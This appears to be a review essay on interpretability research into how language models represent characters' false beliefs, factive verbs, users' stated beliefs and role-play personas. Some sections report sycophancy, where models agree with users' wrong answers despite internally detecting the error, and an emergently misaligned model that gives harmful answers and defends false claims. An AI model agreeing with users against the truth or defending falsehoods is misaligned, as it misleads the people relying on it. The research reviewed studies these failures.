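Sahin and colleagues patched single attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers with 40 heads each. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck, and its owner later drives it to another street. Alice either watches the move or has already left. The question is where she would go to find the truck. The researchers saved one head's output at the last token of a source story and put it in place of the same head's output in a target story. They used three kinds of pair:

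| What differs | Source story and answer | Target story and answer | Answer expected after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice is out of date | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it: Juniper | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it: Juniper | Elm |
| The answer | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it: Juniper | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it: Elm | Juniper |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it: Elm | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it: Juniper | Elm |

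In the first row, the right answer is Juniper Lane in both stories, so copying a head that carries only the answer changes nothing. Copying a head that carries "Alice's information is out of date" should push the model towards Elm Avenue, the truck's old location in the target story. Elm Avenue is wrong in both stories, so the head can't simply have carried that answer over from the source.

One head rarely changes the answer alone, so the researchers measured how far it moves the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The mediation score is

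score = (logit of expected answer − logit of target's correct answer) after patching − (the same difference) before patching

Suppose the target run gives Juniper a logit of 18 and Elm 13, a difference of −5. After patching, the logits are 16 and 14.5, a difference of −1.5. The head's score is −1.5 − (−5) = 3.5. The model still answers Juniper, but patching multiplies the odds of Elm against Juniper by e^3.5, or about 33.

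### Detecting the mismatch and fetching the answer

The heads that mattered in the first kind of pair were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and they signal that Alice's beliefs no longer match the story. The heads that mattered in the second kind were mostly in layers 36 to 46, and they retrieve the answer. Only five heads were in both groups.

Sahin and colleagues then compared the scores of all 1,920 heads across the three kinds of pair: those where only the divergence changes, those where only the answer changes, and those where both change. If the two jobs are separate, adding a head's first two scores should predict its third. The sums correlated with the third scores at 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. The same test on Gemma-2-27B gave a correlation of 0.99.

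The correlation shows that a head does much the same job whether or not the other thing changes. It doesn't show that patching both groups of heads together would have the sum of their effects, because each score comes from patching one head alone. Most of the important heads also do only one of the two jobs, so the sum for such a head is mostly one number plus a second number near zero.

### A belief, a photograph and a copied list

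The results so far do not show that the divergence heads are specific to reasoning about minds. Psychologists had the same concern about children's performance on the false-belief test, so they devised a version with a photograph, which also goes out of date when the world changes. In people, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence that the brain has a mechanism dedicated to reasoning about minds.

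Sahin and colleagues gave the model both versions, plus a third with no people or scenes in it:

| Task | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice watches the truck move |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before it moves | Someone photographs it afterwards |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1] = 'S'` | `b = a`, then `a[1] = 'S'` |

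In the code, `a` is a list of characters, such as D, R and 8. Python counts from zero, so `a[1]` is R until the last line changes it to S. `a.copy()` makes a separate list, so `b[1]` is still R. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b[1]` becomes S.

Much the same heads did the work in all three tasks. These are the correlations between their lists of scores:

| | Belief and photograph | Belief and code | Photograph and code |
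|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Fetching the answer | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The attention heads that fetched the answer in the belief task also fetched it in a plain story where the model only had to give the truck's location. Their scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.91.

A head that matters in two tasks could still carry different information in each. To test this, the researchers took 22 of the belief-divergence heads, computed the average difference in each head's output between outdated and up-to-date prompts in one task, and added that difference in another task. On belief questions, directions from the photograph task shifted the logits towards the other location by 23.2 more than random directions did, compared with 20.9 for directions from the belief task itself and 15.6 for those from the code task. The belief directions had an advantage, because the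 researchers computed and tested them on the same prompts.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On photograph questions, belief directions had 68% of the effect of the photograph task's own directions, and code directions had 23%. On code questions, belief directions had 36% of the effect of the code task's own directions, and photograph directions had 39%. The three tasks therefore share a signal, but each probably also uses something specific to it. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out other heads that deal only with beliefs, since their method would find only heads that mattered in these simple stories.

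### Where the model looks

The proposed explanation for how the model gets from "out of date" to "Elm Avenue" is that the signal works as a pointer. It directs the later heads to the place in the text where the right name is, but doesn't contain the name itself.

To test this, Sahin and colleagues averaged the difference between false-belief and true-belief runs after layer 41, then added or subtracted four times that average. They measured where 26 of the answer-fetching heads, in layers 42 to 46, attended. On false-belief questions, these heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. Subtracting the difference made them attend more to the current location, and adding it on true-belief questions had the opposite effect.

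The edit had less effect on the model's answers. On true-belief questions, the model switched to the old location 31% of the time, but on false-belief questions it switched to the current one only 5% of the time. One likely reason is that the edit came late. Other heads that fetch the answer start at layer 36, and they may already have copied the old location's name to the last token.

The researchers also measured how much of the effect passes through attention. Where a head attends depends on how a vector at the current position, its query, compares with vectors at earlier positions. Restoring the original queries of the 26 heads, while leaving the rest of the edit in place, undid 21% of the shift in logits on false-belief questions and 58% on true-belief ones. Doing the same for other heads in the same layers undid 5% and 7%. So the pointer account explains part of the effect, and some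 of the rest must come about in another way.

The stories also have a confound, because the old location always comes first in the text. A model would therefore give the same answer whether it used the outdated value or the first location. The code task can separate these two strategies. Sahin and colleagues varied which element the question asked about and how much filler came before and after it, then compared the divergence heads' outputs for every pair of 144 programs. The heads' outputs were similar across programs with copies (a correlation of 0.85), and position explained much less (at most 0.21).

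The researchers also tested what counts as out of date. If only the second element of `a` changes, a copy still has the same first element as `a`. Even so, the heads' outputs depended on whether the list was a copy, and hardly at all on whether the element in question differed. Position correlated more strongly with the outputs in this test, so to control for it, the researchers patched one-element lists with the answer at the same position in both programs. The heads still had about 90% or more of their usual effect.

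### Looking up what a character knows

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a model links each character to what that character knows. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

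The mechanism they propose is the lookback. The model puts one copy of an identifier beside a piece of information (the address) and another copy at a later position (the pointer). When the information is needed, attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the information forward. In Llama-3-70B, the steps are:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the words for each character and container carry an ordering ID, which is roughly "first character" or "second container".
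2. By layers 33 to 38, the IDs for Bob and the bottle are also present at the word "beer", next to the ID "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their IDs reach the last token. Attention matches them to the IDs at "beer" and brings back "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the last token uses "first drink" to look up the word itself, "beer".

The best evidence for this comes from a patching experiment by Prakash and colleagues. In the original story, the first drink is beer, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The correct answer is coffee. In a second story, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as it would if the activations already encoded that word. When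 they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations copied at those layers must have carried something like "the first drink", which led the model to the first drink in the original story.

These IDs resemble Feng and colleagues' binding vectors and the positions that Tang and colleagues found models use to look up the contents of boxes.

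Characters can also see each other. If the prompt says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer to what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues patched between stories in which he could and couldn't see her:

| Activations copied | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| At the sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| At the question and answer | after 31 |
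| At both | from 10 onwards |

In layers 24 to 31, the two patches worked only when applied together. This is what we would expect from a lookback, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves them mismatched. It is less clear what the model retrieves. Based on experiments that blocked attention to earlier sentences, Prakash and colleagues speculate that it retrieves the identity of the person Bob can see, then uses that to find what that person knows.

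Nobody moves or refills anything in these stories, so every belief in them is either true or missing. They show how a model works out what a character knows, but not how it handles a false belief. To test false beliefs, the researchers used BigToM, the collection with Noor's pitcher of milk. Patching the last token in about the same layers as before made the model answer "oat milk" instead of "almond milk". They call this result preliminary because BigToM's stories are too irregular for most of their experiments.

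The study also covered only models that do the task well, and it used 80 examples that the model got right. Llama-3-70B was right 95% of the time without the sentences about who sees whom and 92% with them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72% without them and 31% with them, so it may not use the same steps.

### How the two accounts fit together

Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms are parts of one process. The divergence signal would determine whether the model uses the stored value or the current one, and a lookback would then retrieve the word. Both teams studied Qwen2.5-14B, so this is at least possible within a single model.

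The accounts differ in how specific the pointer is. In the lookback account, it identifies a particular character and container. The divergence signal indicates only that some representation is out of date, and is much the same for Alice, a photograph and a Python list. That is enough with one character and two locations. But if Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue, Bob last saw it on Juniper Lane, and it is now on Oak Street, both characters' beliefs are out of date, and the model can't determine from the divergence signal alone which street to name for Alice. It would also need her ordering ID or something like it. Sahin and colleagues propose this kind of test, because with only two locations a pointer is hard to distinguish from a simple push towards one of them.

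They also differ in timing. The information about who can see whom appears at the sentence that states it, well before the question. Sahin and colleagues patched only the last token, so their results don't show whether the model marks Alice's belief as outdated while processing the text or only after the question.

### Stories built to make models fail

Stories with one truck and one move are easy. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for harder ones. It combines actions such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone something or secretly watching, and tracks what each person believes. The search favours stories that a given model gets wrong.

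On the hardest type of story for each model, GPT-4o answered 9% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none correctly. These were the worst cases the search could find. On a random sample of the stories it found, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 57%.

GPT-4o often failed to follow the story itself. Some questions had the same answer whichever character they were about, so the model only had to track what happened. It got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of questions where the answer differed between characters. The failures were therefore not mainly about false beliefs, and a perfect divergence signal would not have helped.

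An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. GPT-5 gave nearly 100% probability to the container where a character would expect to find an object and nearly 0% to the object's true location. GPT-4o was erratic on the same task.

Nested beliefs are still hard. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, point out that a question like "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" can be trivial. If all four watched the cake's last move together, one event settles it. In an earlier benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions about four nested beliefs needed a different event for each person. You and colleagues wrote stories in which every question does:

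| Model, answering directly | One belief | Four nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Average of four models | 73.5% | 20.0% |

With reasoning switched on, average accuracy on questions about four nested beliefs rose to 60.5%. People got 6.7% of those questions right in a small trial, though they couldn't reread the stories. However, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on tasks of this kind than their non-reasoning counterparts. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) credits reasoning with making models less sensitive to changes in the task.

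The errors fit the idea that models answer by looking up a belief in the story and sometimes pick the wrong one. You et al. tested two open models on questions with four nested beliefs. Of the wrong answers, 75% of Gemma 4 31B's and 50% of Qwen3-32B's were correct for a shorter version of the question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. The researchers then hid one paragraph at a time from the model's attention. For errors of this kind, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that determines the answer to the shorter question.

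### A candidate frame tag

A frame tag is an internal signal that marks content as belonging to a story, a belief or some other frame. The divergence signal is a good candidate for such a tag because it works for several kinds of representation and changes the model's answers. It also seems to apply to a whole copied list, including the parts that still match the original. A tag for fiction needs to cover matching parts too, because most of what is true in a realistic novel is also true in reality.

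But something changes in all of Sahin and colleagues' prompts, so the signal might mark any separate copy, or only a copy that no longer matches the original. Only in the first case would it mark a novel whose facts are all correct. Prompts in which the truck stays where Alice left it, or in which the original of a copied list never changes, could distinguish the two.

It is also unclear whether the signal compares a belief with other information in the text or with what the model learned in training. Both of the truck's locations are in the text, and both values of the list are in the program. But when a novel puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, only Rome is in the text, and Paris has to come from training. Sahin and colleagues say they have not shown that their signal is the same as the direction that separates true statements from false ones.

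*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this case, with experiments on beliefs that contradict learned facts, designed and run by a system of AI agents. A prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, and then ask either what James believes or where the final is. In Pythia-1B, a small model, switching off one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy about the belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy about the facts was still 71%. Switching off three later heads cut accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about the belief to 100%.

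So different heads support the two answers even when one of them comes from training. But the second result would also occur if the model, without those three heads, just repeated whichever city the prompt had mentioned. In that case, the heads may help the model switch between context and memory without marking the claim as James's. Patching could help decide between these explanations. If adding the divergence signal from the truck stories to the question about James moved the answer between Los Angeles and New Jersey, the signal would track whether a belief differs from what the model learned in training, as well as from what the text says.

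## How models treat "she believes that" and "she knows that"

In the prompt about James, he believes the final is in Los Angeles, which leaves open where it really is. If the writer had used "knows" instead of "believes", they would also have implied that the final is in Los Angeles. Linguists call "know", "realise" and "forget" factive verbs, because a speaker who uses one normally takes the clause after it to be true. "Believe", "think" and "say" are non-factive.

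A factive verb such as "know" presupposes that the clause after it is true, even in a negated sentence or a question. "Mary doesn't know that the shop is closed" and "Does Mary know that the shop is closed?" both presuppose that the shop is closed. Replacing "know" with "believe" removes the presupposition. A speaker can use a factive verb to slip in a claim without arguing for it, as in "As you know, we've completed the wall", an example from *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025).

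"Pretend" and "imagine" usually suggest that the clause that follows is false. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes imagining from believing. Someone who wrongly believes that he is the head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, but he makes no mistake if he only imagines it. So correcting a false belief can be useful, while correcting an act of imagination is misguided.

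A sentence about Mary therefore calls for three judgements:

| Sentence | Does Mary believe it? | Is it so? | Is the speaker committed to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary believes the Earth is flat | yes | no | no |
| Mary knows the Earth is flat | yes, according to the speaker | no | yes |
| Mary pretends the Earth is flat | probably not | no | no, and the verb suggests the opposite |

Language models respond to some of these differences. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) embedded premises under 23 non-factive expressions, such as "I guess". Conclusions that followed from the premise alone no longer followed from the embedded version, and two versions of GPT-4 correctly became less likely to say that they did.

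Even "thinks" may hint that a clause is false, perhaps because a speaker who thought it was true could have said "knows". Consistent with this, both people and models in Trott and colleagues' study of false-belief stories were more inclined to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". But these sentences differ in more than the verb's factivity, so comparing "John thinks" with "John knows" would be a better test.

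### When the facts intrude on a belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the model reads a statement such as "I believe that X" and must answer the question "Is it true that X?" In another, it reads the same statement and must answer "Do I believe that X?" The right answer to the second question is yes, whether or not X is true.

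The 15 models in the 2024 preprint confirmed that a speaker held a stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. Their accuracy on false beliefs was higher, at 80.7%, when the belief was someone else's.

The 2025 journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true first-person beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025) gives averages for models released before GPT-4o and for GPT-4o and later models:

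| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true claims | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false claims | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop for false first-person beliefs | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop for false third-person beliefs | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were good at recognising false claims, which is probably part of the problem. A model that mistook the false claim for a true one would have had no reason to deny that the user believed it. Here the model's own assessment of the world is changing its answers about what somebody believes, whereas the concern with stories is that pretended content will change its answers about the world.

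The small drop for third-person beliefs shows that the newer models can usually distinguish what someone believes from what is true. The first-person drop may be larger because developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, and in a question about Mary's false belief, the mistake isn't the user's. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

A model should check the facts when a question uses "know". The answer to "Does Mary know that the Earth is flat?" should be no, because nobody can know something false. A model that ignored the verb and always checked the claim would get this question right but the matching question about belief wrong. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models lack a robust understanding that knowledge requires truth. People sometimes use "know" loosely, though, as when someone says "I just knew we would lose" after a win.

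### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated KaBLE's task of confirming a first-person belief with 18 expressions. They used 500 true and 500 false claims and ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each question had the form "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", so the right answer was again always yes. Their main measure is

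gap = accuracy on true claims − accuracy on false claims

Averaged over the models, the gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember", 49 for "am certain", 28 for "believe" and −14 for "seriously doubt". Stated certainty alone can't explain these differences, because "vaguely remember" and "am certain" are near opposites and have almost the same gap.

The negative gap makes sense if models sometimes judge whether the user is right, since this confusion can push the gap in either direction. Suppose a model does this in a share f of its answers, judges every claim correctly, and handles the remaining answers equally well for true and false claims. When it judges the user on a "believe" question, it answers "yes" if the claim is true and "no" if it is false, so the gap is f. On a "seriously doubt" question, it answers "no" if the claim is true, because the doubt is mistaken, and "yes" if it is false,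 so the gap is −f.

The models' written reasoning supports this account. In one example, the user supposes that the First Crusade aimed to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B points out that the rule was Muslim and answers "no", although the question was only whether the user supposes it. Another model sorted 9,000 such responses by their main strategy, which in 42.9% of them was to check whether the claim was true. On false claims, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

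Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. These are the percentages of correct answers on false claims:

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
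| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

All three instructions also mention the user's "stated belief", which might help by making the question clearer. But requiring a fact-check lowered accuracy even with this mention, so the mention can't explain the whole effect of forbidding a fact-check.

Model size doesn't explain the failures either. With "believe" and no added instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B only 33%. An instruction not to fact-check raised the Qwen model's rate to 96%.

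A model that goes from 33% to 96% after one instruction can evidently answer the question, so its original failures mostly came from misinterpreting what the user was asking. But its success doesn't show that it understands belief, because each question repeats the statement and a model could score 100% by always answering "yes". Questions with mixed wording, such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?", would rule out this strategy. The study also left out "know", "pretend" and "imagine", and it tested no closed commercial models.

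The first internal evidence comes from attention. In nine of the ten models, the last token of the prompt attended significantly more to a false claim when the model then answered wrongly. Nguyen and Salim reduced attention to the claim while the models wrote their answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy in confirming that someone holds a false belief from 59% to 71%, while accuracy in judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. Of the other models, one got worse and the rest gained little or nothing.

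### The user's belief and the model's assessment

Most of the evidence from inside models on how they treat users' beliefs comes from research on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice exam questions. Seven models of about 7 billion parameters chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, but all seven models agreed less often when the opinion was attributed to an expert other than the user.

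Models seem to mix up belief and fact more when the belief is stated in the first person. The user's belief affects the model's answer about the facts more than another person's belief does, and in KaBLE the facts affect the model's answer about the user's belief more than its answer about Mary's. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

Wang and colleagues looked for where the user's opinion takes effect by converting the activations after each layer into scores for the four answers, as if the model had stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores with and without the opinion diverged around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion present, the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer.

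They also found that first-person and third-person prompts formed separate clusters in the last layer, with a cosine of −0.04 between the expert versions. This doesn't show that the model represents whose belief it is, because the prompts contain different pronouns and a cosine near zero is weak evidence of separate representations. Copying last-layer activations from prompts without the opinion did reduce agreement with the user, but copying activations that late in the model is close to copying the answer itself.

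In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for a signal that the user's claim is false. He compared prompts in which the user gives a wrong answer with prompts in which the user gives a right one. He also compared true and false statements with no user opinion. In each of 12 models, he ranked attention heads by how much their output changed in each comparison. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. On Gemma, a probe for one distinction transferred to the other with an AUROC of 0.83.

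Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help this model avoid agreeing with wrong users but aren't needed for judging isolated facts. Accuracy was also unchanged in Qwen3-8B, but it was already only 50%, so it could not have fallen much.

Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway. Wang and colleagues found that the right answer never gains a clear lead, but Pandey's conclusion can still be true, because a signal that "Sydney" is wrong does not necessarily favour "Canberra". The shared heads may instead respond to how plausible the claim is.

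This experiment also can't show whether the model represents the user's belief, because the user endorses an answer in both kinds of prompt and only the truth of that answer changes. The comparison therefore tests for the model's own assessment of the answer.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, probed something different, which is whether a model gives in when a user pushes back. They took activations from the end of the model's second reply, with 500 examples of giving in and 500 of holding firm for factual claims, and the same numbers for opinions:

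| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Giving in on facts and giving in on opinions therefore look similar in Gemma and rather different in Llama. But the user holds the same view whether or not the model gives in, and the probe reads the activations after the model has written its reply. So the probe can detect whether the model gave in without detecting a representation of the user's belief.

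Whether a user's message contains an answer may affect the model's answer more than how firmly the user disagrees. In *Not One Belief*, supplying the correct answer corrected at least four times as many wrong answers as asking again or agreeing with the model did. It worked with or without the words "you are wrong". A probe of speaker commitment may therefore appear to track the user's stance when it only tracks the answer in the message.

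The probe by Farquhar and colleagues comes closest to testing a reported opinion. It followed Alice's opinion of a film review, or perhaps only matching words. With the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL, they got a similarly clear result only after repeating her opinion several times. They did not test a version in which Alice "knows" that the review is positive.

Models' answers depend on the verb, and their activations contain some information about whether a user's claim is true, but it isn't known whether they represent who is vouching for a claim. No published study appears to compare activations for the same clause after factive verbs like "knows" and non-factive verbs like "believes", or to probe directly for speaker commitment.

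### A crossed test with six verbs

A suitable experiment would put the same clause under six verbs, once with true content and once with false content. For example, "Mary knows that" could introduce either "the Earth orbits the Sun" or "the Sun orbits the Earth". The choice of verbs matters, because Mary's belief and the speaker's commitment have to vary independently:

| Verb | Does Mary currently take it to be true? | Is the speaker committed to it? |
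|---|---|---|
| knows | yes | yes |
| believes | yes | no |
| thinks | yes | no |
| forgets | no | yes |
| pretends | no | no |
| imagines | no | no |

In each half, one of the three verbs commits the speaker, so Mary's attitude doesn't help predict the speaker's commitment. Each verb appears equally often with true and false content, so actual truth is independent of both Mary's attitude and the speaker's commitment.

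The researcher would first apply a probe, trained on plain facts and then frozen, at the end of the clause. If the probe tracks the model's own assessment, it should score true content above false content after all six verbs. If it tracks Mary's belief or the speaker's commitment, its scores should depend on the verb.

The test would also identify a probe that only detects odd sentences. "Mary knows that the Sun orbits the Earth" is odd because the content is false, while "Mary pretends that the Earth orbits the Sun" is odd because the content is true. A probe for oddness would therefore score false content higher after "knows" and true content higher after "pretends".

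New probes for Mary's belief and the speaker's commitment could succeed just by recognising the verb, because each verb determines both labels. As another control, the researcher should train these probes on some verbs and test them on others, such as "realises" and "suspects". Reversing the word order gives a further check. In "The Sun orbits the Earth, Mary believes", the verb comes too late to affect the activations at the end of the first clause, so any difference between verbs there would reveal a mistake in the experiment.

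Some clauses should describe things the model can't have learned, such as whether Mary's neighbour owns a canoe. The model then has no remembered fact to use, so if it represents speaker commitment, it should treat the clause as true after "knows", uncertain after "believes" and probably false after "pretends".

Finally, the researcher would ask the three questions from the start of this section and patch activations from one verb to another. Replacing the activations for "believes" with those for "pretends" should change the answer about what Mary believes, but not the answer about whether the Sun orbits the Earth. If the second answer also changed, the verb used to report a claim would be affecting what the model treats as true.

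## Role-play, persona training and implanted facts

In role-play, a model speaks from inside a frame, whereas a speaker who says "Mary believes the Earth is flat" describes one from the outside. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882, for example, will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that physicists later concluded doesn't exist. The role might change only what the model says, or it might also change what the model treats as true.

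### Fifteen people from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests this with ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as an Athenian chronicler. Historical figures suit the purpose because historians know roughly what they believed, and because the model has learned which of those beliefs were wrong. For each persona, another model wrote 120 statements of each kind. These examples are for Darwin:

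| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two false statements, which should get similar scores from a probe that tracks only actual truth. A probe that tracks the persona's beliefs should score the statement about the aether higher.

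Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B these personas in four ways:

- A system prompt, which comes before the conversation, described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave facts about the person's life without naming the person.
- Fine-tuning trained the model further on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training started from a short document about the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the document, and then on the character's descriptions of itself.

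The system prompt and the fine-tuning made Llama identify as the character almost every time, and 32 biographical facts did so about half the time.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on bad medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Their misaligned Llama gave harmful answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from 0%. They tested this model on 13 other categories of statement, from Holocaust denial to plain facts.

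### A scale from false to true

Raw probe scores from different models aren't comparable, so the researchers rescaled them:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is the probe's score for a statement, and F and T are its average scores for ordinary false and true statements. Ordinary false statements therefore average 0 on this scale, and ordinary true statements average 1. The lift is how far training moves a set of false statements along the scale.

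Suppose that before training F is −4, T is 6 and the aether statement scores −1. Its calibrated score is 3/10 = 0.3. After training, F is −3, T is 5 and the statement scores 0.2, so its calibrated score is 3.2/8 = 0.4, a lift of 0.1. Training can rotate the truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each model whose weights had changed.

They also tested behaviour. They wrote a false claim into the model's previous reply and had the user object that many experts disagree. The defend rate is how often the model then stood by the claim. Another test asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama:

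| Training | Lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning made the model sound like the character but hardly changed the probe's readings. This is partly because few of the training answers can have asserted the falsehoods in the test. The training questions were the same for every persona and included "Who are you?" and a question about a smell that brings back memories.

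In one example from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a model fine-tuned to play Darwin asserts that the aether exists. When the user objects, the model drops the claim but stays in character, replying that it is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, so backing down may just be part of the role. But modesty can't explain the whole result, because the fine-tuned personas defended 65% of the true statements from their era.

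### Problems with the comparison

The three rows of the table don't measure quite the same thing. For emergent misalignment, the lift covers only statements that deny atrocities or praise the people behind them, while the defend rate covers all 13 categories. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category, including plain facts, where the lift was close to zero. Across categories, lift and defend rate were not significantly related. Some of the 56% therefore reflects a general reluctance to withdraw false claims, which the probe doesn't detect.

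The figure for character training is also uncertain. Sturgeon and colleagues report +0.124 as a lift in one place and as a gap at layer 30 in another. The gap is the change for falsehoods the persona would accept minus the change for those it would reject. Layer 30 is a poor place to measure the lift or the gap, because a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance there when the statements were in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe works, the gap was +0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning.

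Character training seems to go deeper than persona fine-tuning, but the size of the effect depends on the probe. With the original model's probe and scale, the gap at layer 56 fell to +0.04. When the researchers kept that probe's direction but recalculated F and T for the trained model, the gap rose to +0.39. To check whether the new probe was only picking up differences in subject matter, they also removed the direction that separates the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones, and 61% of the gap remained.

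Character training also lowered the scores for modern truths that the persona would reject, such as continental drift for Darwin. The trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The amount of training doesn't explain why emergent misalignment had the largest effect. An Ada Lovelace persona trained on about 7,000 examples, as many as the misaligned Llama, defended 3% of its false claims, compared with 46% for the misaligned model. Its lift was +0.17, compared with +0.44.

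### The persona's own mistakes

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, but the probe does respond to the persona. Once the model took on a character, the probe scored the falsehoods that the character would accept above those it would reject. These are the gaps at layer 56 of Llama, in raw probe scores instead of the scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Gap | Personas with a positive gap |
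|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical facts | +0.46 | 15 of 15 |
| System prompt | +0.86 | 15 of 15 |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.93 | 15 of 15 |
| Character training | +0.56 | 14 of 15 |

Taking on a persona generally lowered the probe's scores for false statements, but the scores fell less for those the persona would accept. The probe still did not classify these statements as true. The researchers call this smaller drop selective protection.

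Persona fine-tuning has the largest gap here, although it had almost no lift. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model together with its persona prompt, which produces a gap of +0.86 on its own, so the fine-tuning may have added very little to the gap.

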